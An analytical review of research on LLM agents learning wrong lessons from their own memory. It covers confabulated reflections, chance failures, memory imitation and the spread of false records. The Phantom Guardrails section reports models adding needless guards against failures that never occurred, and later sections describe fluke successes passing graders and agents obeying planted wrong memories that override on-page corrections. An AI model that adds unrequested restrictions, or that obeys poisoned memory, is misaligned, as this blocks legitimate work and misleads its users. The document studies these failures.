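The main results table lists original solving times of 2 to 14 attempts for the 16 frozen environments and a total of "0/16" solved. Dixit and colleagues write that none of the 16 reached a solution within the ten attempts allowed in the reruns, but 12 of the listed times are nine or lower. The times add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. Reflexion writes one reflection per failure, so an environment with two reflections in a 15-attempt log was probably solved on the third attempt.

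The agent therefore seems to have solved most of these tasks while every reflection in its memory named the wrong object. Ten of the 12 are also among the 14 that Dixit and colleagues judged too hard for the model. Either the original agent solved tasks that the rerun could not, or the listed figures are not solving times.

An agent with such a memory could have succeeded for ordinary reasons. It may have followed the task description and ignored the reflections, or got lucky after enough attempts. Some of the advice, such as a sensible order for searching a room, may also have helped regardless of the object.

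Another possibility is that the labels are wrong. Dixit and colleagues took each target object from the name of the folder that holds the environment's game file. If they paired folders and logs in the wrong order, the reflections about a tomato could come from a task that did involve a tomato. That would explain why the wrong task stayed the same for 14 attempts and why none of the 121 reflections named the right object. It fits less well with the environments where the destination was right, since a mix-up would produce those only by coincidence. Nothing in the paper establishes a labelling error, but the logs are public, so anyone can check by reading the task in the log for the mug environment.

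Newer models may not make this mistake. On the same environments, GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, but it still solved only two of the 16 environments, and its repetition rate averaged 0.53. Both models are several generations old, so neither result shows how often current agents make the mistake.

GPT-4o mini's results also show that the criterion is crude. A reflection can name the mug and still blame the wrong step, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would miss this. In one environment, GPT-4o mini's reflections all named the object and so met the criterion, but they were written as numbered plans. The model then entered the text of the plans as actions and received "Nothing happens" each time.

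### Does more detailed feedback lead to better diagnoses?

Dixit and colleagues argue that it does, based on Reflexion logs from four benchmarks. One of them, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that meets a customer's requirements.

| Benchmark | Feedback | Reported as frozen | Reported average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 | 0.64 |
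| WebShop | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Pass/fail | 46 of 100 | 0.059 |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 | 0.59 |

The HotpotQA row cannot use the same definitions as the other rows. If 46 of 100 questions had a repetition rate of at least 0.5, the average over all 100 would be at least 0.23, not 0.059. According to the text, the 46 are questions the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, and 0.059 is how often it corrected a wrong answer from one attempt to the next. The text then compares this rate with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop as if those were also correction rates, but they are repetition rates, for which higher is worse.

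The WebShop result is also more ambiguous than the label suggests. In 56% of the reflections from frozen WebShop tasks, the model described what had gone wrong, such as clicking the wrong item, but gave no reason. Dixit and colleagues count this as a form of confabulation. These reflections are unhelpful, but under the definition used here they are closer to the opposite of confabulation, because they do not add a cause that the feedback did not support.

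Without the HotpotQA row, the frozen rate is still 17% with unit tests, compared with 32% and 82% with pass/fail signals. But writing a short function differs from shopping or searching a house in many ways besides the feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment has to keep the tasks and models the same and change only what the model is told after a failure.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with written answers instead of agent runs. One of their benchmarks sets specialised tasks with a list of requirements for each answer. Five models had up to five attempts at 30 tasks each, and Yen and colleagues measured how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt.

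The models repaired 36.5% of the missed requirements when they received no feedback and could not see their earlier answers. They repaired 34.4% when they saw their earlier answers and were told only that these had failed. With a critique from a model that did not know the grading criteria, they repaired 36.8%, compared with 73.8% when the critic knew the criteria.

The critic without the criteria is the nearest equivalent to reflection after a pass/fail signal, since it has to work out what was wrong with a failed answer. Its explanations helped no more than starting over. The experiment did not check whether the stated faults were real, but critiques that regularly found the real faults should have produced some improvement.

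Pass/fail feedback was enough for Sonnet 4.6 to improve. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 17 to 26 points higher with that feedback than with the same number of independent attempts. Yen and colleagues suggest that it could work out the fault by reasoning about its own code. The same feedback changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. A bare failure signal therefore does less damage when the fault is in the material the model can see, as a bug is in a program, and the model is strong enough to find it. The export log doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't record the backup.

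Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a good response either. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions that models made after specific feedback, and it labeled 22% as addressing none of the points raised. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48% of its revisions. In one case, the feedback showed the name of the function the tests called. The model noted that its own code used a different name but didn't change it.

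### Guards against failures that never happened

In all these cases something had really failed. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when nothing has failed. In the systems it studied, a model improves an agent's scaffolding, which is the software around the agent, such as its prompts, input parsers and the guards that block forbidden actions. The model reads records of past behaviour and proposes changes meant to prevent the failures it finds there.

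Wang and colleagues built a small board game in which the right proposal was to change nothing. Every recorded move was legal and tagged as legal. The model could choose from a menu of four additions, including a guard against a "special-rule violation", though a program confirmed that none had occurred. Five models each did 12 runs per condition, and three further patterns together accounted for 180 runs.

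| What the model received | Runs in which it added the guard |
|---|---|
| Legal moves with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves in which a square happened to recur | 15 of 60 |
| The same moves, with a statement that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same moves, with a neutral instruction | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves with a planted recurring square | 13 of 60 |
| Legal moves with patterns unlike any board-game rule | 0 of 180 |

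When the records contained a violation, the models added the guard in all 60 runs, so they understood what it was for. In the 15 cases where they added it needlessly, they said that repeated moves to the same position probably broke a special rule. Many board games have rules about repetition or occupied squares, but this one did not. The original instruction described the records as "failing games", and the neutral one described them as "logged games".

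In these single proposals, a needless guard therefore required three things: a pattern that resembled a familiar rule, uncertainty about whether the list of rules was complete, and an instruction worded as if there were failures. ReasoningBank's failure instruction is also worded as if the run contains a fault worth a lesson, although that run has at least been marked as failed. The export agent's lesson also resembles a familiar rule, since large pages do cause time-outs on many servers. These similarities suggest that wrong lessons may form under the same conditions, but Wang and colleagues did not test stored lessons.

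The 25% rate should not be taken as typical. One model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 cases in its 12 runs, and two of the five models produced none. Three models added later produced two cases in 36 runs. The results of 0 in 60 runs are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The whole experiment used one simple game. In a separate test with a security theme, needless fixes appeared in up to 98% of cases, but the effect disappeared once Wang and colleagues corrected flaws in the design and allowed for justified caution.

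Neutral wording did not always prevent the needless guard when models worked in a loop. Wang and colleagues had models propose guards over four rounds, with a neutral instruction and a display of the agent's perfect score. The system could add guards but not remove them. The needless guard was in place in 1 of 60 sequences after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never added it in a single proposal, added it in 5 of its 12 sequences. Wang and colleagues think the job of adding guards created the same pressure as the assumption of failure had before.

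The guard blocked no legal move and so did not lower the score, which left a system that judged changes only by the score with no reason to reject it. A stricter rule, which accepted only changes that raised the score, still accepted the guard in 2 of 60 sequences when a model proposed it together with useful fixes. Wang and colleagues then required the model to cite a recorded failure that the guard would have prevented, and had a program confirm it. Under that rule, the system never accepted the needless guard and still adopted both useful fixes in all 60 sequences. The program could confirm failures with certainty because the game's rules were fully known. In the export example, a similar check would confirm that the request timed out, but not that the page size caused the timeout.

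## Chance successes and failures recorded as causes

An agent can also make a good decision and fail anyway. Suppose an agent sends out invoices every night with one of two tools, A or B, which cost the same to use. Tool A has succeeded in 162 of its last 180 runs and tool B in 108 of its last 180. The agent picks tool A, and this time it fails. Tool A's success rate changes from

$$\frac{162}{180} = 90.0\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{162}{181} \approx 89.5\%$$

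while tool B's stays at 60%. Tool A would have to fail another 89 times in a row before its record sank to tool B's level. If failures are independent of one another, the agent should use tool A again tomorrow.

A model that has to explain the failure may still attribute it to the choice of tool. If the two tools fail independently, tool B had a 60% chance of succeeding that night, so "tool B would probably have worked" is a fair statement about that run. But an agent that switches to tool B for that reason lowers its chance of success from about 90% to 60% on every later night.

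Chance failures are common. A tool that is 90% reliable and run once a night will fail at least once in 30 nights with probability $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$. An agent that reflects after every failure will therefore almost certainly have to explain a chance failure within a month.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

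Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards thought that outcomes should not count, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. The four who believed they had ignored the outcome did the same. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger than in the original study, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations.

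Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black learns something about the mix, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing. A tool with 180 recorded runs is close to the ordinary deck. A failure should count for more when the agent has used a tool only once or twice, because that tool is closer to the unknown deck.

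Baron and Hershey also used the decks in an experiment with 111 students. Each student imagined that a classmate was betting for both of them and that a red card won $20. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense only after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held more black cards. Yet when the classmate won, switched and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, switched and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

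*Hindsight bias* is a related error in which people who know what happened think it was more likely all along. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave people short accounts of events such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were also told an ending, which in most cases was false. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told an ending judged it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

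The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, readers who believed that the British had won gave a rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, a model told that a run failed might cite a line in the log that it would not have cited after a success.

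The evidence for hindsight bias in this form is weaker than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper, with 890 people, and two failed ones. Findings about people also do not necessarily apply to language models, though Nakayashiki cites one study of legal judgments in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. For agents, the important question is whether they store lessons based on chance results and then act differently because of them.

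### An experiment with assigned outcomes

Nakayashiki tested this directly in *Lessons from Luck*, the paper that reprints ReasoningBank's failure instruction, using 256 invented settings. Each setting had a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools. A log gave the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse tool in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki kept only settings in which the better tool would stay clearly better even if it failed once more and the worse tool succeeded once more.

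For each setting, the experiment went as follows:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent read the log and called either the better or the worse tool. The script then assigned a success or a passing error, so the quality of the decision had no influence on the result.
2. A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it. It received ReasoningBank's success instruction after a success and its failure instruction after a failure.
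3. A fresh session of the same model, the reader, received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same decision with the opposite result, a true but irrelevant note, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave a total of 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before the main experiment began.

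After a previous run with the better tool, readers chose the worse tool this often, averaged over the 11 models:

| Memory item | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bare order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

A reader might switch tools simply because the last run failed, whatever is in its memory. To remove that effect, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences, which compares how much the result of the previous run mattered to readers with a lesson and to readers with the irrelevant note. Let $p$ be the rate at which readers chose the worse tool, where each lesson comes from the result that the reader saw:

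$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta &= (p_{\text{failure, lesson}} - p_{\text{success, lesson}}) - (p_{\text{failure, note}} - p_{\text{success, note}}) \\
&= (0.116 - 0.001) - (0.004 - 0.001) = 0.112
\end{aligned}$$

The 95% interval is 0.097 to 0.126, so the lesson accounts for nearly all of the switching, and being told only that an attempt failed accounts for very little.

This result is striking because the lesson contained no new observation. The model had written it from the last run, and readers already had the full log and knew that the run had failed. However, the prompt described the memory items only as saved from earlier runs, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the lesson drew on further experience. An agent that knew how many runs a lesson was based on would be better able to discount it.

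The lesson also had an effect only after a reported failure. When readers saw the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The advice may have seemed relevant only after a recent failure, or the lesson may have worked partly by reporting the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests distinguishing between these explanations with a memory item that records the failure but gives no advice.

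### When switching might be reasonable

A failure can be a sign that a tool has just broken, in which case its long record no longer applies. In half of the settings, a note in the log ruled this out by specifying that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. The difference-in-differences was 0.042 in those settings and 0.181 in the other half, where the log contained only the counts.

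Using the worse tool was a clear mistake in the settings with the statement. In the others, it depends on how likely a breakdown was. Let $q$ be the probability, before the failure, that tool A from the invoice example has just broken and will now fail every time. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{q}{q + 0.1\,(1 - q)}$$

If $q$ is 1%, the probability that tool A is broken rises to about 9%. Tool A's chance of success on the next run is then about 82%, still well above tool B's 60%. Switching to tool B improves the chance of success only if $q$ is above roughly 5%. According to the prompt, the log had been stable for months and both tools were operational that day, so such a high value is hard to justify.

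Readers with the irrelevant note had just as much reason to suspect a breakdown, but they hardly ever switched. So even if some of the switches were defensible, the lesson prompted them. However, the two halves used different settings, and Nakayashiki does not treat the comparison as a test of whether the statement about independence helps.

### How the lessons went wrong

In one setting, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to try the other tool immediately in the same run, which is sensible if the run allows another call. But on the next run, the reader called the worse tool first and gave the lesson and the recent failure as its reasons. With the irrelevant note, the same model chose the better tool and said the earlier failure made no difference.

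The lesson may therefore be sound, and the reader may have applied a recovery step before anything had gone wrong. Other lessons were worse. After a single failure, Grok 4.7 wrote that a tool's historical success rate is only "a weak tie-break", although the log for that setting showed 155 successes in 180 runs against 119 for the other tool. Mistral Large 4 wrote that a lock timeout, an error that occurs when a database record stays in use for too long, showed contention specific to the current connection. The run had returned only the error message, so the model confabulated this cause. The reader cited the timeout as its reason for switching.

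Nakayashiki picked these examples by fixed rules, but did not measure how often lessons took either form. The share of lessons that named the worse tool does not indicate whether they misled their readers. None of Grok's lessons from chance failures named that tool, but they still misled its readers. Claude Opus 5.5's readers never chose the worse tool, although two thirds of its lessons named it. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 explained that about one failure in eight runs was to be expected, and advised keeping the tool with the better record.

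### Differences between models, and two changes to the instruction

The difference-in-differences was zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but reached 0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Because each model read only its own lessons, the experiment doesn't show whether the unaffected models wrote better lessons or read bad ones more carefully. A developer who uses one model to write lessons and another to read them would have to test that pair.

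Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. One added a short note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that basis. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one, which also let the model answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

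| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, added note | Lesson, single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
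| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both changes reduced the average, but neither worked for every model, and neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction reduced the average more. It differs from the original in its neutral wording and its option to change nothing, and either or both may explain the reduction.

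The experiment could not penalise an instruction for making the model too cautious about drawing lessons, because every failure in it was temporary. A model that wrote "nothing needs to change" after every run would have got a perfect score, even though it would write the same thing after a tool had really broken. A fair test of either change would mix chance failures with real breakdowns and count the model's mistakes on both.

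When simply told to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never did so in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 did so four times. Yet both switched tools in more than a tenth of cases after reading their own lessons. A developer who tested these models only with planted bad instructions would have missed the problem.

The results are otherwise weak evidence about agents at work. Nakayashiki tested one lesson, read once, before one choice between two tools, and the reader never acted on its choice. An agent with hundreds of lessons may do better or worse. Chance can also make whole self-improvement runs differ from one another. The 11.6% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in practice, because nobody has measured how often they face such a choice. The readers also had the advantage of an accurate tally of each tool's past results, which most agents don't have when they read their memory.

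### Accidental successes

Lucky successes had almost no effect in the same experiment. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, readers chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The difference-in-differences was 0.002. The largest effect was in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 settings with the lesson and in none with the note.

Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of the instructions could explain the contrast, since ReasoningBank's failure instruction presupposes a fault and calls for ways to prevent it. The log probably mattered too, because after a lucky success a reader could see at once that the other tool had the better record. A lucky success may do more damage when an agent has no such record, because nothing contradicts the lesson drawn from it.

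*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge whether agents had earned their successes on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. Of the 7,937 runs that the official grader had accepted, the model flagged 412, or 5%, as flukes. In 345 of these, the agent had given no final answer. Many of the tasks had "N/A" as their correct answer, because what the user asked for did not exist, and the grader accepted a blank response as a match. An agent that gave up halfway could therefore get the same mark as one that had searched thoroughly and found nothing.

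Two people checked a sample of 200 accepted runs, half of which the judge had flagged. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 86 of 94 flagged runs as flukes and found three more among the 100 the judge had passed. If 3% of all the runs it passed were flukes, the judge would have missed over 200, though the sample is too small and uneven for a firm estimate.

In an early version of the system, one accidental success led to a harmful lesson. A task asked which repositories (code projects) with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and it wrote a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The agent then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks that did have matching repositories. It answered "N/A" to those too, and failed all eight attempts at each task.

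The advice is correct, since "N/A" is the right answer when nothing qualifies, but it doesn't include a way to find out whether anything does. The model had the answer in advance, so it could write a lesson without working out how an agent should reach it. This differs a little from ordinary luck, but the result is similar because the system stored a success as if it showed how to do the task.

In a later version, Song and colleagues excluded flukes from the examples of success and hid the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons. The new lesson explained how to list the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With it, the agent completed the same three tasks in all eight attempts. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show which change helped, because both were made at once.

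In a broader test, Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, and success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points across the five websites. The largest drop was on the map site, which also had the most flagged runs. This test has a similar problem, because removing the judge also removed its written diagnoses of failed runs. Flukes may therefore explain only part of the drop.

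Checking whether a run succeeded is not enough to catch these cases. In *MemGuard* (2026), a verifier checks runs before they enter the agent's memory. It wrongly accepted 9.3% of failed runs, and a further filter stopped 38 of 60 wrongly accepted runs. The 9.3% does not include accidental successes, because the benchmark used to measure the verifier's errors counts them as successes.

### Comparing several attempts

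A single run can't show how much of its result was due to luck. Song and colleagues therefore have the agent attempt each task eight times with the same memory, and a model then looks for what separated the good attempts from the bad. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory, 61.3% with lessons that summarised each attempt separately, and 70.1% with lessons drawn from comparing attempts. The two kinds of memory also differed in the number and length of their entries, so the comparison may not explain the whole gap between them.

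Attempting every task eight times takes a lot of compute, and many real tasks, such as sending invoices, can't be repeated at will. Keeping a tally of results with each lesson would take less compute, but has its own problems. Song and colleagues also limit what a model may conclude from a single failure. In their prompt, they explain that one attempt isn't enough to distinguish a bad method from a good method carried out badly. They forbid blanket rules such as "never use X" and tell the model to write down what to verify instead. With this prompt, the invoice agent would respond to tool A's failure by storing advice to check whether tool A is still failing, instead of advice to avoid it.

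## Why later runs fail to correct a wrong lesson

The export agent reads "always use small pages" before every nightly run, and this can prevent later runs from exposing the lesson as a mistake. The lesson can keep the agent from trying the action that would refute it (avoidance). The agent can also repeat whatever its memory describes (imitation), and new entries that build on the lesson can look like further evidence for it (self-citation).

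### Avoidance

With the lesson in its input, the export agent requests only small pages, but half of those requests also fail during the backup. These failures don't contradict the lesson "large pages cause time-outs", because the agent hasn't requested a large page since the first night. They are a reason to look for another cause, but a model could just as well attribute them to pages that are still too large.

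Suppose the agent instead requested a large page on 5% of nights. Over 104 nights that gives about five tests. Each has an even chance of success during the backup, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

A single successful request for a large page would refute the lesson "large pages always time out here". Showing that page size makes no difference would take more tests, and none of them would reveal the backup. But an agent that obeys the lesson never requests a large page, so it runs none of these tests in 104 nights, and more nights would not change that.

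A wrong lesson that recommends an action is easier to correct than one that forbids an action, because every run that follows it tests it. If a lesson recommended a format that the server rejects, the next run that used the format would fail. This is a practical reason for the rule in Song and colleagues' prompt against advice such as "never use X".

However, testing a lesson risks causing the failure it warns about. If large pages really did time out, the first request would fail on five nights, and the agent could recover by retrying. An agent shouldn't test "never delete the customer database" this way, because it might not be able to undo the deletion.

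The case for avoidance as an explanation rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. In Nakayashiki's study, some models dropped the better of two tools after one chance failure, but the experiment ended with that choice, so it couldn't show whether they would have returned to the better tool later.

### Imitation

The evidence for imitation is much stronger. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved the most similar past tasks and their outputs as examples. The more the new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored outputs.

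They then varied which finished tasks entered the memory:

| What the system adds to the starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two agents worse than storing nothing new. To test whether wrong outputs were the cause, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but saw the correct path in each instead of the agent's own. The version with correct paths did better from the start. When the agent stored every output, or every output a model approved, the gap widened as the tasks went on. This is good evidence that errors accumulated, because the two versions differed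 only in whether the examples were correct. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent overtook the version with correct paths.

However, these memories were whole outputs, which an agent can copy more directly than advice, and none contained a causal lesson.

Later results can also help to remove bad entries. In another test, the system deleted an entry once agents had retrieved it for several tasks and done badly on them on average. When the strict check graded those tasks, scores rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When a model graded them, the hospital agent gained 0.7 points, but the other two lost 3.0 and 7.6. This kind of correction therefore depends on the grader, and agents that grade themselves may score their own work too highly.

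Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested how agents perform when the retrieved memory is plausible but wrong for the task. They wrote short lists of dos and don'ts that mentioned real buttons and links, so an agent could easily follow the advice and still fail. On 77 WebArena tasks, the five tested models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of runs, as judged by another model. The runs that followed it succeeded 17% to 31% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without memory. The models that did best without memory lost the most, up to 25.5 percentage points. For the three weakest models, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

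The agents rarely changed course afterwards. Some runs had left the path the agent took without memory. In two of the models, only 7% to 15% of such runs with wrong advice returned to that path by step 14, compared with 27% to 42% of those with helpful advice. Returning doesn't always correct a mistake, since the path without memory often failed too.

A second benchmark tested this more directly, and evidence against the wrong memory made almost no difference. In one group of tasks, the web page showed an explicit correction, but the memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Four models solved between 4% and 25% of these tasks without memory. With the wrong memory, three solved none and the fourth solved about 2%.

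A general warning reduces the harm from wrong memories, but also the benefit from helpful ones. When Chen, Bai and Yuille instructed Qwen3.5-27B to verify before acting, the harm fell by 17.2 points and the benefit by 11.0 points.

The experiment shows how strongly agents follow wrong advice once they have it, but not how often real memories are wrong. People and a model wrote the advice for the experiment, and in all 77 tasks memory had already changed the outcome for at least one model. Lessons also could not accumulate, because no run wrote to a memory that a later run would read.

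### Self-citation

Suppose the export agent also runs at noon, when there is no backup and nearly every request succeeds. It reads the lesson, uses small pages and succeeds. A model then writes a new entry, "small pages prevented a time-out". The same happens the next day. The agent's memory now contains three entries with page size as the cause of time-outs, and a model that reads them may treat them as three separate findings.

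Only one large page ever timed out. By the earlier calculation, that makes the page-size explanation two thirds likely. On the same assumptions, three independent time-outs at night would raise this to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

The noon runs don't favor either explanation, because both predict that small pages succeed at noon. If each entry linked to the runs behind it, a reader could see that all three entries are based on the same night.

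Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied the effect of an agent reading its own notes in a deliberately simple setting:

1. A store starts with ten records about one invented fact, a figure for a company that doesn't exist. Some records give the true figure, and the rest give a version with one digit changed.
2. A program draws eight of the records at random.
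3. A model reads them and answers a question about the figure. Nothing warns it that some records may be false.
4. The program adds the answer to the store as a new record and never deletes anything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 150 times.

The main measurement is how often a model gives a false answer when a certain share of the records in front of it is false. Chen and colleagues call this the copy function. Let $f$ be the share of false records in the whole store and $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ the resulting probability that the next answer is false, averaged over all possible draws. If $n$ is the number of records including the new one, then on average one step changes the false share by

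$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

The share of false records in the store tends to rise when the next answer is more likely to be false than a randomly chosen record.

### When does a single false record spread?

Suppose a store holds 100 records, one of them false. A random draw of eight includes the false record 8% of the time. If the model copies it in a quarter of those cases and otherwise answers correctly, the next record is false with probability 0.08 × 0.25 = 2%. That is more than the current false share of 1%, so the share tends to grow. If the model copied the false record in only 5% of those cases, the probability would be 0.4% and the share would tend to shrink.

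In general, let $k$ be the number of records drawn and $c$ the probability that the model copies the false record when exactly one of the $k$ is false. The false share rises on average if

$$k f c > f, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c > \frac{1}{k}$$

With eight records, the threshold is 12.5%. A model that rejected a lone false record four times out of five would still accept it 20% of the time, which is above the threshold. Reading more records lowers the threshold because each record has more chances to reach the model. However, the extra true records may also make the model less likely to copy the false one.

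The formula holds only if every record has the same chance of retrieval, each step adds one record, and nothing leaves the store. False records must also be rare enough that a draw seldom contains two of them.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, with 10% of the starting records false. It correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. But only about 19 runs ended with a mostly false store, so a rule that always predicted a fall could have been right in as many as 341. The copy rates also came from the same runs, so the result is a check of the model's consistency rather than a forecast.

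The direction of drift is also a poor guide to how a store that starts out mostly false will end up. When 90% of the records were false at the start, the formula gave a downward drift for four of five models, but most of those models' runs still ended with mostly false records.

### Two very different endings

Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, 173 finished with more than half of the store false, usually nearly all of it. In 39 runs, less than a third of the store was false at the end, and only eight runs fell in between. The false share could never reach 100% because the one true record from the start stayed in the store.

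Whether a model keeps repeating an error can depend on its first answer. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the eight records drawn at the first step were false. In one run, the model gave the true figure anyway and went on to answer correctly 148 times out of 150. In the other, it gave the false figure and never answered correctly. At the end, 7% of the records in the first run's memory were false, compared with 99% in the second's.

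Even when only one of the ten starting records was false, half of 20 runs with that model ended with mostly false records. Among larger models that started with 90% false records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with mostly false records in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, although both are now well behind the frontier.

Models resisted false records better when they already knew the answer. Given eight false records about a capital city, they gave a false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. In the matching test with invented facts, they always gave the false answer. An agent's lessons about a particular company's server are closer to the invented facts, since training can't have taught the model when that server's backup runs. The model's general knowledge may even favour the wrong cause, as it does with large pages.

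### Early corrections and a filter that backfired

Because the store only grows, a correction is worth most when the store is small. Adding one true record to a store of ten that is 90% false lowers the false share to 82%. Adding it to a store of 159 with the same share lowers it to 89.4%. Chen and colleagues added a fixed number of true records at different times and counted how often the store still ended mostly false:

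| True records added over 150 steps | All early | Evenly spread | All late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any corrections the figure was 47%, so 45 late corrections did not help. Each figure comes from only 15 runs. When the researchers repeated the test with 220 runs for each schedule, the rate without corrections was 79%, so the original percentages are unreliable, but the schedules ranked in the same order.

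They also tried a consistency filter, which admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records just drawn. The filter helped when the store started out mostly true, but when it started out mostly false, the filter rejected corrections and admitted errors. Three models whose stores had averaged 73% to 93% false without the filter all ended above 99% false with it. This filter was very simple, and those in working systems usually consider more than agreement. Even so, adding one after bad lessons have built up may protect those lessons from correction.

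Labels showing where each record came from reduced the damage in only two of five models. In further tests, labels helped only if they were related to whether a record was true. Marking an entry as the agent's own is therefore not enough, because such entries can be right or wrong.

The experiment shows accumulation, since every record in the store was traceable, but its setup is very different from an agent with causal lessons. The records are answers to one factual question, and the model never acts on them. It therefore cannot discover a false record through a failed run, which is the main way a real agent might notice a mistake.

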